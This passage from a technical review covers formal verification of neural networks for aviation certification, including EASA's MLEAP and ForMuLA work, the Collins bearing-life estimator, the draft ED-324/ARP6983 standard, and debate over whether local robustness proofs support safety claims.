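Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on using such evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out certification objectives in a concept paper, whose second issue covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* explains that the concept papers leave several areas where further research has to identify practicable ways for applicants to show that a product meets an objective ("means of compliance"). The MLEAP research project examined methods for assessing training data, generalisation and robustness. EASA expects the project's findings to support RMT.0742, its rulemaking task on AI.

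The most relevant example for regression is ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace that published its report in April 2023. It applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an overestimate could delay a repair and an underestimate could cause an unnecessary one.

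Collins also submitted networks for this task to the verification competition. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe three convolutional networks with about 5,500 to 28,000 neurons and three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays within limits when a few inputs change.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate responds in the expected direction when readings shift steadily by 5% to 20%. For example, a bearing that shows more wear should not get a longer predicted life.
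- **If-then:** when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe how Collins replaced each requirement that applies to the whole operating range with local properties at the test points, then used bounds to look for proofs and simulation to look for counterexamples. This made the problem manageable, but the local proofs do not establish the original requirement between the test points. Kirov and colleagues left bounding that approximation to future work.

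EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key certification objectives, but that the tools had to handle larger networks. The tools have improved since then, as the 2026 competition results on the Collins set showed. The 17 violations among its 62 problems do not give the estimator's failure rate, because the set mixes different properties and perturbation sizes.

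ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), the published standard that distinguishes stability from sensitivity, applies beyond aviation. It also includes criteria for relevance, which is how much each input influences the output, and reachability, which is the set of states that a system controlled by a network can enter.

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are still drafting the planned aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when the two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By early December 2026, the target had moved to 31 December, according to the web page of the EUROCAE working group responsible, *WG-114*. The supporting information and example use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to work without them.

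Cofer's outline of the draft as it stood in 2023 shows where the searches would fit. Developers first define the operating range and train the network. They then have to show that the trained network has no unintended behaviour between the training points (generalisation), under small changes around those points (stability), or near the edge of the operating range (robustness). Finally, they have to show that the program on the aircraft preserves the trained network's properties, a step where rounding matters. The published text may differ from this outline.

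*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty in the United States about how to certify machine learning for aircraft, although its research ended in 2024.

### Whether local proofs support a safety claim

One argument for formal evidence is that the usual alternatives are weak. Software engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of a program and that each part traces to a requirement. Cofer argues that neither check works for neural networks, because full test coverage is too easy to achieve and individual weights do not correspond to design decisions.

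Two tests are enough to cover the two-neuron network, meaning that each neuron has been both on and off. At (0.4, 0.4) only the second neuron is on, and at (0.4, 0.6) only the first is on. The outputs, 0.8 and 1.3, both meet the requirement, so the tests miss the violation at (0.5, 0.4).

Formal searches can also expose unintended behaviour. Cofer reports that using Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network revealed a case where the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The same study confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction.

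Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, doubt that robustness around individual points supports any safety claim. They object that the regions around the points are arbitrary, that meaningful perturbations are hard to define, and that nobody can list all the inputs a system will meet. They were writing guidance on autonomous vehicles and had classifiers in mind.

The first two objections are weaker for many regression networks. Measured sensor noise gives a physical reason for the size of a box, and a surrogate has a reference calculation that defines the right answer. Khlaaf and Ryan themselves call formal verification promising for well-specified systems that engineers could also build by traditional methods, and most surrogates fit that description. Cofer expects early progress with networks that have a few numerical inputs with known ranges. But a physical input does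 not guarantee a well-founded specification, as the opposing-loads example showed for the Airbus rule.

The objection about future inputs is harder to answer, since a thousand boxes cover almost none of a high-dimensional operating range. One possible reply is to check each input as it arrives. CROWN took about 3 milliseconds per operating point on the Airbus surrogates, so a maintenance program could compute bounds around every new set of loads with little delay and send the unproved cases to the full simulation. For the Airbus prototypes, however, almost half of the test points would have needed the simulation.

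Even a proof covering every input would apply only to the network. Bloomfield and Khlaaf (2020) recommend organising assurance as claims, arguments and evidence, which makes missing steps easier to see. Suppose the claim is that sensor noise will not cause an engine to inject a harmful amount of fuel. A verifier can provide evidence that noise within assumed limits changes the fuel estimate by at most a certain percentage. The argument also needs evidence that the actual noise stays within those limits and that the controller's software matches the verified network.

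The safety assessment also has to explain what the controller does with a wrong estimate. If the controller averages many injections, one large error may be harmless, while smaller errors that always have the same sign could build up. Proofs about single estimates do not distinguish these cases, so engineers have to analyse the controller and the engine together before deciding what tolerance the fuel sensor should meet.
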